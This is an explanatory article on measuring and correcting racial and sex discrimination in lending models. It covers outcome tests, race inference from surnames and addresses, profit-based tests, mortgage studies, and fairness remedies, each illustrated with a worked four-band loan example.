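A common test for prejudice, which economists call an outcome test, compares how often each group's approved loans default. The reasoning is that a lender prejudiced against a group would approve only its safest members, so their loans would default less often. In our example, the lender applied the same cut-off to both groups, but the test suggests that it is too lenient towards group B, because approved borrowers in group B default more often than those in group A (15% against 12.5%).

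The averages differ because they include people well above the cut-off. Three-quarters of group A's approved borrowers come from the top band, compared with half of group B's. This problem is called inframarginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found evidence in 4.5 million North Carolina police stops that it can make outcome tests misleading in practice. It can also conceal discrimination. If our lender refused half of group B's applicants in the 80% band out of prejudice, group B's default rate would fall only to 13.3%, which is still above group A's, so the test would still suggest leniency towards group B.

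One solution is to compare only borrowers at the cut-off. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) states the condition as

E(Y | group A, S = t) = E(Y | group B, S = t)

where Y is the outcome, S the score and t the cut-off. In our example, 20% of borrowers in the lowest approved band default in both groups, so the lender passes. In practice, few loans sit exactly at the cut-off, and an outsider may not know where it is.

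Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a test that needs only group averages. It indicates discrimination against a group if the lender approves that group less often and its approved borrowers repay more often. Suppose the lender holds group B to the same standard as group A, or an easier one. If group B is safer overall, the lender will approve it at least as often as group A. If group B is riskier, its approved borrowers will repay no more often than group A's. So if the lender approves group B less often and its approved borrowers repay more often, the lender must be holding group B to a tougher standard.

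The reasoning requires group B's share of applicants to move in one direction as risk rises. In our example it more or less does, rising from 18% of the top band to 40% of each of the next two and 77% of the bottom one. The lender approves group B less often, but group B's borrowers also repay less often, so the test correctly finds no discrimination. If the lender held group B to a cut-off of 90%, group B's default rate would drop to 10% and the test would detect the discrimination.

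Gaebler and Goel checked this requirement on data from an online lender, law schools, bail decisions and police stops, and it held approximately in each. It can fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other. In their counterexample, a lender applies the same 50% cut-off to both groups but approves 38% of one and 50% of the other, and the first group's loans are repaid more often (67% against 62%). Blattner and Nelson found unequal precision of this kind in American credit scores, so the requirement is worth checking for each lender. The test is also conservative, and would miss the prejudiced lender who refused half of group B's second band.

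### Refused applicants never get the chance to repay

The equal opportunity figures above depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender can't observe. Its records show 420 repaid loans in group A and 136 in group B, but they contain no outcomes for the 120 applicants refused in group A and the 240 refused in group B.

A tester who calculates equal opportunity from the loan records alone will get 100% for both groups, because everyone in those records was approved. The true share of applicants who would repay that the lender approved is between 78% and 100% for group A, and between 36% and 100% for group B. The low figures assume that all the refused applicants would have repaid, and the high figures assume that none would have. The ranges overlap so much that the tester can't tell from the records which group has the lower rate.

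Most testers narrow the range by assuming that the score is as accurate below the cut-off as above it. This is risky because the model was trained on approved loans, which include few people like the rejected applicants. Blattner and Nelson's approach of following rejected applicants' other debts is better, though someone may treat a car loan and a mortgage differently. A lender could also approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and record how many default. In our example, 20 such loans in the 60% band would produce about 8 defaults. This is probably the most reliable evidence a lender can get, but the lender has to weigh its value against its own losses and the harm to the people who default.

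The tester can check calibration only for people who received loans, because the records have no repayment data for anyone else. The AIR, the SMD and the adjusted gap don't need that data.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

All of these measures require the tester to know who belongs to which group. Outside the mortgage market, American lenders generally may not ask. An exception allows voluntary questions asked purely to test the lender's own compliance, but Kumar and colleagues describe it as very rarely used.

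Testers usually fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and updates it with the applicant's address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area. P(g | r) is the share of all members of group r who live in that area, and the sum runs over every group r′. Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and that 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant is Black is then 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%.

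The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true because, for example, relatives often live near each other. The tester must then decide how to use the 75% probability. They can count the applicant as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a White one, assign the most likely label, or assign a label only if its probability is above some threshold. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) tried such thresholds on public mortgage data, with location as the only clue to race, and found that the error in the estimated gap was sensitive to the choice of threshold.

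*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) checked a version of the method that adds first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. It labelled 91% of White voters correctly, but only 65% of Black voters. It labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as White. The paper gives an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, but this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

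Errors of this kind usually shrink the measured gap if they are unrelated to the lending decision, because each labelled group then contains some members of the other, which pulls the averages together. In the example, if the tester randomly mislabels 100 members of group B as A and 60 members of group A as B, the measured approval rates become 74% and 47%, and the AIR rises from 0.5 to 0.63.

But the errors are rarely random, because they depend on where people live. BISG tends to mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly White areas, and they may be richer than other Black applicants. Suppose the lender approves 80 of the 100 mislabelled members of group B and 30 of the 60 mislabelled members of group A. The measured rates are then 83% and 31%, and the AIR falls to 0.37.

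Xin and colleagues saw both effects when they linked the voters to car insurance prices. Using reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. If the method had mixed up the groups at random, the measured gap would have shrunk to $1.71, but the gap using inferred race was $3.42. The distortion may be smaller in lending data, because the premiums in this study were averages by postcode, age and sex, so they were bound to vary with the same addresses that the method uses to guess race.

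*STRATA* (2025), which proposes a competing method, cites research by Greenwald and colleagues on small-business loans in which errors in inferred race distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43%. Xin and colleagues say those errors understated the gap, and cite two mortgage studies in which inferred race overstated it. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that surname and address generally can't determine the size of a gap, only a range of possible sizes. A lender that also makes mortgages could at least infer race for its mortgage applicants, whose race it knows, and see whether the errors overstate or understate the gap.

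### Profits on 79,251 personal loans

Coots and colleagues applied the profit test to a real lending model. Their main data were 79,251 three-year loans that the online platform made in 2019, with each borrower's monthly repayments. For each group, they pooled the loans and calculated the internal rate of return, the annual rate i at which the repayments are worth exactly what was lent:

sum lent = Σₜ Cₜ / (1 + i)^(t/12)

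Cₜ is the amount the group paid back in month t. The analysis used BISG probabilities as weights for race, and it used first names to estimate the probability of being a man or a woman.

| Borrowers | Average annual rate charged | Default rate | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
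| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers on the platform paid higher interest rates than White borrowers, but the difference was too small to cover the higher losses on their loans. Women paid almost the same rates as men despite defaulting less. The returns therefore suggest a different conclusion from the one a tester would draw from interest rates alone, which is that the platform charged Black borrowers more and treated men and women alike.

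Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest target returns and the largest losses, yet the platform earned less from them. Safer loans therefore don't explain their low returns, since the platform set higher target returns for riskier loans.

Shopping around might also have explained the gaps. If Black applicants and men were better at rejecting expensive offers, the loans they accepted would be less profitable. Coots and colleagues used a second set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. Estimated earnings were still lowest for the same groups. This estimate is less certain than the main one because it extrapolates from people who took loans to people who turned them down.

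The remaining explanation is the miscalibration described earlier, in which the model underestimates risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimates it for women. Besides changing approvals, correcting this by adding race and sex to the model would have raised interest rates by an average of 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. The correction would improve calibration but widen the gaps between Black and White applicants in both approvals and interest rates. Coots and colleagues suggest looking for new inputs that would correct the miscalibration legally, but don't know what these would be.

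An adjusted gap would not have shown any of this, because when a fully automated model ignores race and sex, adjusting for all its inputs leaves no gap. The findings on profit apply only to prices, because the profit test cannot detect bias in refusals. If a lender turned away half of its minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, returns would still be equal across groups.

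The racial findings are somewhat uncertain because race was inferred. The platform couldn't estimate race for about 15% of borrowers or sex for 17%. Coots and colleagues think errors in the remaining estimates may have made the racial gap look smaller than it was, though the insurance results show that such errors can also make a gap look larger. BISG also uses the applicant's address to estimate the probability of being Black, so the improved model may have learned partly about neighbourhoods instead of race. The finding about women doesn't have this problem, because the estimate of sex used only first names.

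### Mortgages

Mortgage records include the applicant's reported race, and people at the lender make the final decision, so a regression-adjusted gap can reveal unequal treatment. Bhutta and colleagues estimated this gap from nearly 9 million applications filed in 2018 and 2019, using a confidential version of the HMDA data that includes credit scores. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The first rate is more than twice the second, but the AIR, which compares approval rates (82% and 92%), was about 0.89.

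They then accounted for possible explanations in steps. The gap between Black and White applicants was 9 percentage points before rounding. It fell to 4.3 points after they accounted for the recommendations of the race-blind underwriting software that most lenders use. Adding credit score, debt payments, loan size relative to the property's value and other details reduced it to 2 points. The same steps reduced the gap for Hispanic applicants from 3.1 points to 2 and then to 1. A well-known study by Munnell and colleagues in the early 1990s, which also used detailed financial controls, found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

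Even the last 2 points may not be discrimination, according to Bhutta and colleagues, because the data leave out things such as savings. The software isn't given applicants' race, yet it recommended Black applicants 1.5 points less often than White applicants with the same recorded finances, so the two groups must differ in something unrecorded. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, this difference was close to zero, so it does little to explain their remaining gaps of 1 and 1.4 points.

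The second piece of evidence comes from comparing the 100 largest lenders. Those that were strictest with White applicants had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, and the most lenient had almost none. Stricter lenders also had unexpectedly good repayment records, which suggests that they were screening for real risks. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because lenders that refuse hardly anyone have little opportunity to discriminate. They would have small gaps even if prejudice caused the gaps at stricter lenders.

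The study tests only for disparate treatment. It doesn't examine whether lenders' requirements beyond the software's are justified when the government bears most of the credit risk. Bhutta and colleagues say these extra requirements may raise disparate impact issues. The study also controls for credit scores as given, so its results leave out any harm done by noisier scores.

The evidence on mortgage prices is more contested. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied loans that government-backed companies or agencies guarantee. The guarantee protects the lender against default, so a borrower's risk shouldn't explain much of the difference in interest rates. They found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than others of equal risk, over $450 million a year in total. On loans backed by the mortgage companies Fannie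 Mae and Freddie Mac, online lenders' gaps were about as large as other lenders'. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves borrowers with small deposits and lower credit scores, online lenders had smaller gaps in 2009–2015, and again for refinancing in 2018–2019.

But a mortgage's interest rate is only part of its price. Borrowers can pay "discount points" at the start to get a lower rate. If one borrower pays $2,000 up front and another pays nothing, the second will have the higher rate even if the lender offered both the same choices. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) used data on rates, points and fees together. They also found higher rates for minority borrowers, but differences in points offset the gap in rates. Lenders offered minority and White borrowers the same menu of rates and points, and total fees didn't differ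 between the groups.

In the 2018–2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained rate gap of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. A study of 2020 data by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, found larger differences. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* reports that Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than similar White borrowers on a $200,000 conventional loan and $542 more on an FHA loan, including discount points. Black and Hispanic applicants also had refusal rates 2 to 3 percentage points higher after controls, close to what Bhutta and colleagues found.

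Points are a convincing reason not to treat a difference in interest rates as a difference in price, but they don't explain why minority borrowers choose higher rates and lower upfront costs. Bhutta and Hizmo suggest that these borrowers may have less cash or different preferences. A loan officer's advice could also influence the choice, and comparing the menus offered to borrowers would not detect that influence.

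Repayment data can't easily settle the disagreement, because the profit test is harder to apply to mortgages than to the platform's personal loans. Government guarantees absorb much of the loss from mortgage defaults, so a high default rate may cost the lender very little, whereas on an unsecured personal loan it directly reduces the return. Borrowers of different races also tend to repay mortgages early at different rates, which changes how much interest the lender collects.

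## How the remedies work: changing data, training or outputs

We can try out each remedy on the lender with 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. To compare costs, we assume that a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $400.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 360 | 80 | $50 |
| 80% | 120 | 80 | $0 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | −$100 |
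| 40% | 60 | 200 | −$200 |

The lender approves the top two bands in both groups. It earns $22,000, all from the top band, and its AIR is 0.5.

### Reweighting and relabelling old records

Suppose the lender once lent to 1,000 people exactly like these and recorded who repaid: 480 of the 600 in group A and 240 of the 400 in group B. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record a weight, so that group and outcome are no longer related in the training data:

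weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the share of records that would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Group A makes up 60% of the records and 72% of all borrowers repaid, so repaid loans in group A would make up 0.6 × 0.72, or 43.2%, of the records if the two were unrelated. They actually make up 48%, so their weight is 43.2 ÷ 48, or 0.9.

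| | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 480 | 0.9 | 432 |
| A, defaulted | 120 | 1.4 | 168 |
| B, repaid | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |
| B, defaulted | 160 | 0.7 | 112 |

In the weighted records, 72% of each group repays. The lender then trains its model as usual, without group as an input, but counts each record by its weight. If its software can't handle weights, the lender can duplicate some records and drop others until the counts match the last column. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends the method to numerical outcomes, which would include interest rates.

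Reweighting works best when the labels are past decisions by biased staff. Suppose 100 people in each group had identical finances, and loan officers approved 80 from group A and 60 from group B. A model trained on those decisions would give lower scores to applicants from any postcode where many members of group B live, because the postcode helps predict the officers' decisions. Reweighting gives both groups a weighted approval rate of 70%. The postcode then no longer helps predict approval, so the model would not lower applicants' scores because of it.

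When the labels record repayment, they contain no officer's prejudice for the weights to correct. If the other inputs reveal who belongs to which group, a model trained on the weighted records will give both group B's 60% band and group A's 80% band a 72% chance of repaying, though four in ten of those group B borrowers will still default. If the model's only inputs are the bands, the weights make the bands less distinct, and the predicted chances become 87%, 78%, 58% and 47%. A lender that requires an 80% chance would then refuse the second band, and the AIR would fall from 0.5 to 0.33.

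Kamiran and Calders also describe a case for using the weights when the labels are accurate. In their example, some borrowers can rely on their families if they lose their jobs. The bank can't see this, but it correlates with ethnicity, so a model may use ethnicity as a stand-in. They argue that the bank should not be allowed to profit from this, even though the prediction is accurate. But removing ethnicity's influence on the prediction would be enough to prevent that. The weights go further and make the two groups' repayment rates look equal, regardless of why they differ.

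Most old decisions reflect both prejudice and risk. Suppose the officers approved the top two bands, except that they refused half of group B's 80% band out of prejudice. They approved 80% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 50 percentage points. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, use a formula that separates out the part that applicants' finances explain:

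explained gap = Σ (share of A in band − share of B in band) × average approval rate in band

The average is the midpoint of the two groups' approval rates. The top band contributes (0.6 − 0.2) × 1, or 40 points. The second band contains a fifth of each group, and the officers approved nobody in the other two, so these three bands contribute nothing. That leaves 10 points unexplained, which equals the effect of the prejudice. Ordinary weights would remove the whole 50-point gap.

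Relabelling has the same problem, but it at least starts in the right place. Kamiran and Calders call it "massaging" the data. The lender ranks applicants with a preliminary model, then changes the label of the most promising refused applicants in group B to "approved" and of the weakest approved applicants in group A to "refused". The number of swaps is

swaps = gap × (number in A) × (number in B) / total = 0.5 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 120

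If the ranking is accurate, the first 40 changes in group B correct the 40 prejudiced refusals. The next 80 approve people whom unbiased officers would have refused, and the 120 changes in group A wrongly refuse its entire 80% band. A lender that could estimate the unexplained gap could make fewer changes.

### Removing or transforming a proxy

Deleting the protected attribute usually isn't enough to remove bias. When Kamiran and Calders removed it from a German credit dataset, the gap between groups in the model's predictions fell only from 11.1 percentage points to 9.3. The gap remained because other fields carry the same information, an effect they call redlining. The next step is to also delete the fields most strongly correlated with the protected attribute.

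Correlation alone doesn't show whether a field is useful only because it reveals an applicant's group. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to refit the model with the protected attribute included and see whether the field's effect changes. Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in one postcode, the north side, and a lender knows only its applicants' postcodes.

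Without group in the model, a north-side postcode lowers the predicted chance of repaying by 11.7 points, from 77.1% to 65.5%. With group included, the effect of postcode drops to zero and group accounts for a 20-point difference, so postcode was acting entirely as a proxy for group. If its effect had fallen only to 9 points, most of its predictive value would have come from something other than group.

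Black and colleagues reported that most lenders search by dropping one input at a time. This can miss a proxy spread over several fields. If two fields reveal the same thing, deleting either changes little, because the model can still use the other. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) therefore defines a proxy as any portion of the model, including a combination of inputs, that both affects the output and correlates with the protected attribute. Such a proxy can remain after a repair that equalizes the groups' average outcomes.

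Deleting proxies also does not close any gap that comes from applicants' finances. In the four-band example, the score already contains everything that predicts repayment, so removing the postcode would leave the AIR at 0.5.

A lender can transform a field instead of deleting it. In a method by Feldman and colleagues, cited in *FairReweighing*, the lender replaces each value with one based on the applicant's rank within their own group. If the median income is $50,000 in group A and $40,000 in group B, the model might receive $45,000 for an applicant at either median. Income still separates richer from poorer applicants within each group, but no longer reveals which group an applicant belongs to. But the lender has to know each new applicant's group to find their rank.

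*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proposes a correction that uses the proxy instead of the applicant's group. Suppose that living on the north side lowers a person's credit score by 15 points. The lender restricts the model so that the postcode adds back those 15 points, and the rest of the credit score remains usable. Moving to the north side would then have no overall effect on the prediction. But a tester who changes the postcode and keeps the credit score the same will see a 15-point bonus for living on the north side, much as in the earlier example of the applicant with unequal pay. The lender also needs a sound causal estimate of the 15 points.

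### Penalties and adversaries in training

A fairness penalty makes the training software minimize the gap along with the model's errors:

training loss = prediction error + λ × gap

The lender chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy it will give up for a smaller gap. Suppose the model gives each band a single score, the error is the average squared error, and the gap is the squared difference between the two groups' average scores. The best scores are then:

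| λ | 90% band | 80% band | 60% band | 40% band | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 80 | 60 | 56 | 10 |
| 2 | 78 | 80 | 60 | 61 | 7 |

With λ at 1, the difference in average scores halves, but a cut-off of 80 still approves the same people. With λ at 2, the model ranks the 80% band above the 90% band. The same cut-off now approves only the 80% band, which is a fifth of each group, so the AIR is 1 and the lender's profit is zero.

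The penalty works better in a model with many inputs. If a record of rent payments and the default rate at the applicant's college predict repayment about equally well, the penalty shifts weight to whichever differs less between groups. But the penalty doesn't distinguish bias from useful information. Tenev (2024), an economist at a federal bank regulator, warns in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* that it can waste the predictive power of inputs that correlate with group but are unrelated to any bias in the labels. He set the penalty at 0.2 in his test and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

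This choice can cause disputes inside lenders. An interviewee told Black and colleagues that some modellers would reject an alternative scoring 0.49 on a standard accuracy measure because the original scored 0.50. Interviewees thought this inconsistent, since the same firms might let a model's performance drop by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it. The complaint seems fair, and a firm could reasonably start from the drop it already tolerates when setting λ.

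Adversarial training replaces the fixed penalty with a second model. As *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes it, the second model learns to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output. The first model learns to predict repayment while making the second model's predictions fail. In the example, guessing group B for applicants in the bottom band and A for the others is right 74% of the time. Guessing A for everyone, without seeing their bands, is right 60% of the time. Training is meant to reduce the accuracy of guesses based on the band from 74% to 60%.

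The two models have opposing goals, which can make training slow and unstable. Merrill, Jones and colleagues avoid the second model in *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, which FairPlay, an algorithmic fairness company, produced together with the National Fair Housing Alliance. They measure the difference between the groups' whole distributions of scores and add it to the loss. They describe two practical advantages. The method can use a probability that someone is Black instead of a definite label, and it can learn from refused applicants, because comparing scores doesn't require knowing who repaid. The second advantage is untested in the study, which had no data on refused applicants.

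### Training with race, then averaging it out

Leaving race out of training encourages a model to use other fields as substitutes. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove those proxy effects without deleting the fields, and Tenev adapted it to machine learning. The lender includes group during training, so that the model assigns its effect to group itself and not to the postcode. For each new applicant, the lender then calculates a prediction for every possible group and averages them:

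final prediction = Σ P(group) × prediction(applicant's other fields, group)

In the earlier example, officers refused half of group B's 80% band. A model trained on their decisions, with postcode but not group as an input, would give applicants in this band a 64% chance of approval on the north side and 93% elsewhere. If the lender approves only applicants whose predicted chance is above 70%, it refuses everyone in this band on the north side, including 64 members of group B. The AIR is then 0.32, worse than the officers' 0.375.

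When group is included as an input, the model predicts approval for 100% of group A and 50% of group B in this band, wherever they live. The average, weighted by each group's share, is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50, or 80%. The lender assigns this 80% prediction to every applicant in the band and approves them all, which restores the AIR to 0.5.

Averaging does not reduce the gap further, because the remaining gap reflects the officers' legitimate use of risk. Insurers call the same formula the discrimination-free price. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that if the outcome doesn't depend on group once the other fields are known, this price equals the one from a model trained without group. When the labels record repayment, the four-band score meets this condition, so averaging would not change it.

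The lender must also decide how much weight each group gets. Population shares are the natural choice, but *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) allows others, for instance to keep prices right on average. With population shares, a very small group barely influences the result, which matters when a field means something different for that group. In Tenev's mortgage data, lenders refused 75% of Hispanic applicants whose debt payments exceeded 80% of income, compared with 80% of other applicants with such debts, although Hispanic applicants fared worse overall.

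Tenev's alternative takes the most favourable prediction instead of the average. In the example, everyone in the 80% band gets 100%. This helps any applicant who would have been approved as a member of another group, but it raises scores overall. If the lender scales them back down, the gap can be wider than under a model that never used group.

Both versions can fail if the officers discriminated by place. If they refused everyone on the north side, in both groups, the model would predict refusal there for A and B alike, and averaging over group would change nothing. The lender would have to average over postcodes too, and would lose any legitimate information they give about risk. Taking the best prediction over every combination of group and place would not solve this, because nearly every applicant would get a good prediction for at least one combination.

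Unlike the correction that Coots and colleagues tested, averaging doesn't use the borrower's own race in the prediction, so it also loses that correction's improvement in calibration.

### Moving the cut-offs

A lender can also keep the same model and change which applicants it approves. If it approves group B's 60% band, the AIR rises to 0.625. Profit falls to $18,000 because 24 of the 40 new borrowers repay and 16 default.

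The lender could instead refuse the 120 applicants in group A's 80% band, 96 of whom would have repaid. The AIR rises further, to 0.667, and profit stays at $22,000 because the lender only breaks even on those loans. Group B gets no additional loans. A lender that watches only the ratio and its profit would prefer this to approving more of group B, so anyone judging a remedy should also check the number of approvals in each group.

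More sophisticated rules can have the same effect. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalize approval rates among people who would repay (equal opportunity). In the earlier example, doing this by raising group B's approval rate to 81% turns a $22,000 profit into a $7,000 loss.

Hardt and colleagues instead look for the most profitable cut-offs that satisfy the rule. In this example, these cut-offs leave group B's decisions unchanged. The lender refuses group A's entire 80% band and 58 of the 360 people in its top band, which lowers the share of group A's repayers it approves to 56.7%, the same as group B's. Profit is about $19,100.

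"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" argues that equal opportunity shifts the burden of an inaccurate score from the disadvantaged group to the lender, which can respond by collecting better data. A perfect score would satisfy the rule at no cost to the lender. The lender has an incentive to improve its score here, because the rule costs it $2,900. But the heavier burden falls on 148 people in group A who would have repaid and no longer get a loan. A lender could prevent this by also requiring that approvals not fall in any group, but it would then have to raise approvals in group B, which would cost much more.

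Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Two cut-offs may not be enough to meet both conditions, so the lender may need to choose some applicants by lottery. In group A, the most profitable solution here approves only the top band, which contains 67.5% of the group's repayers and 30% of its defaulters. To match both figures in group B, the lender could approve everyone in the top two bands, plus 30 of the 40 people in the 60% band and 20 of the 200 in the 40% band, chosen at random. Approving the best 210 applicants in group B instead would produce two more repaid loans, but the approval rates for repayers and defaulters would no longer match group A's.

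*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects to such lotteries because they ignore differences in score among applicants who fall between the cut-offs, and because members of one group can't get the same chance of a loan as members of another. In this case, someone in group B with a 60% chance of repaying has a three-in-four chance of a loan, while someone in group A with an 80% chance of repaying has no chance of one.

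Lenders may want the default rate among approved applicants to be the same in both groups, and likewise among refused applicants. At present, 12.5% of approved applicants in group A and 15% in group B default, and 50% and 57% of refused applicants would default if given loans. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) equalized both rates across groups on American credit-score data with a small loss of accuracy. But the rule for White applicants could not be a simple score cut-off, so some of them would have been refused while others with lower scores were approved.

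### Aligning scores and favouring one group near the cut-off

Score alignment adjusts one group's scores so that a single cut-off produces similar results for both groups. The simplest version adds a fixed number of points. A more thorough version gives each member of group B the score of the person at the same rank in group A. Group A's top 60% are all in the 90% band, so group B's top 60% would receive a score of 90, including everyone in its 60% band.

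The lender would then approve 80% of both groups and lose $6,000. Aligning group A's scores to group B's would also equalize the approval rates, at 40%. The lender would make a profit of $16,000, but again no one in group B would be helped. Aligning scores also worsens pricing. At the 20% interest rate that earlier gave an 8% return on the top band, the expected return on a loan to a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying is −28%.

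Hardt and colleagues use two hypothetical cases to show a deeper limit on any remedy that uses only scores, groups and outcomes. In the first, the score draws on something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the second, the score uses only wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines repayment. The statistics on scores, groups and outcomes are identical in both cases, so the remedy applies the same shift. That shift removes the effect of language in the first case, but gives equally wealthy people from different groups different scores in the second. The lender has to look at the score's inputs to know which case applies.

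Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues adjust only borderline cases. They reason that a biased officer starts from an applicant's merits and then adds or subtracts a little for group membership, which changes the decision only near the cut-off. Nobody in the example scores between 60 and 80, so a cut-off of 70 gives the same decisions as before. With a band of 10 points on either side, the lender approves everyone in group B inside the band and refuses everyone in group A. This combines the two simple changes above and raises the AIR to 0.83.

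The band's width should match the size of the bias. Kamiran and colleagues suggest estimating it from data known to be free of discrimination, or asking an expert. Another version of their method treats applicants as borderline if several models disagree about them. Their reasoning suits a model that copies human decisions, but not one that predicts repayment accurately. In an accurate model, group B's applicants with a 60% chance of repaying fall below the cut-off because four in ten of them would default, not because an officer was biased.

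| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | AIR | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 480 | 160 | 0.50 | $22,000 |
| Approve B's 60% band | 480 | 200 | 0.63 | $18,000 |
| Refuse A's 80% band | 360 | 160 | 0.67 | $22,000 |
| Favour B near the cut-off | 360 | 200 | 0.83 | $18,000 |
| Equal opportunity, raising B | 480 | 325 | 1.02 | −$7,000 |
| Equal opportunity, most profitable | 302 | 160 | 0.79 | $19,100 |
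| Equalized odds, most profitable | 360 | 210 | 0.88 | $15,000 |
| Align B's scores to A's | 480 | 320 | 1.00 | −$6,000 |

### Access, race data and the attribute flip

A lender that buys its score from a vendor usually can't retrain the model, so it can only change the outputs. This requires the least access to the model, but the lender must know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. Most changes to data or training require that information only while the model is being built.

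| Remedy | Access needed | Group needed at decision? | Gap it targets | Passes an attribute flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, relabelling | Training records, retraining | No | Gap in the labels | Yes |
| Deleting a proxy | Training records, retraining | No | Effect of that proxy | Yes |
| Ranking a field within groups | Model inputs, retraining | Yes | Gap in that field | No |
| Penalty, adversary | Training software and records | No | Whichever gap the lender measures | Yes |
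| Averaging over group | Training records, retraining | No | Effect of group and its substitutes | Yes |
| Group cut-offs | Scores and outcomes | Yes | Approval or error rates | No |
| Score alignment | Scores | Yes | Gap in scores | No |
| Favouring B near the cut-off | Scores | Yes | Approval rates | Not near the cut-off |

"Yes" in the last column covers only a flip of the applicant's recorded group, not of a name or postcode.

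The two kinds of test can find gaps in opposite directions. If the lender favours group B near the cut-off, switching an applicant's group changes the decision for all 300 applicants in the 60% and 80% bands, and only the group B version is approved. The paired gap is 30 percentage points in group B's favour. Yet the lender still approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, a group gap of 10 points in group A's favour.

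Even remedies that use group only in training are awkward for lenders that keep race data from their model builders. If a separate team calculated the weights, the model builders could still infer group from them. In the example, a repaid loan with a weight of 1.2 can only belong to group B.

Outside mortgages, remedies that require the lender to know an applicant's group at decision time would also have to rely on inferred race. Xin and colleagues checked a method of inferring race that correctly identified 65% of Black voters. If the lender identified members of group B at the same rate, only about 26 of the 40 people in group B's 60% band would get the loans intended for them.

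## Experiments comparing the remedies and their costs

In the four-band example, we know each applicant's true chance of repaying, so we can see exactly what a remedy does. Real lending decisions mix prejudice with risk, so nobody can check which of a model's refusals are unfair. In 2024, Tenev addressed this problem by adding a bias to real mortgage decisions, so he knew which refusals it had caused.

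### A planted bias

Tenev started with 2,067,993 applications for 30-year home-purchase mortgages from the 2018 HMDA data. Lenders had refused 9.5% of Hispanic applicants and 6.2% of everyone else. He picked approved Hispanic applicants at random and changed their approvals to refusals until the group's refusal rate had doubled. He then trained models on the altered records and checked their decisions against the original ones. A well-corrected model should approve the applicants whose approvals he had reversed and still refuse those whom lenders had refused. The original decisions may also reflect prejudice, so even a perfect result would show only that a method had removed the bias he added.

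The table shows refusal rates for applications held back from training. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen application that was originally refused as riskier than a randomly chosen one that was originally approved. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | Hispanic applicants refused | Others refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | |
| Altered decisions | 19.3% | 6.2% | |
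| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
| Fairness penalty | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |
| Averaging over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Most favourable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |

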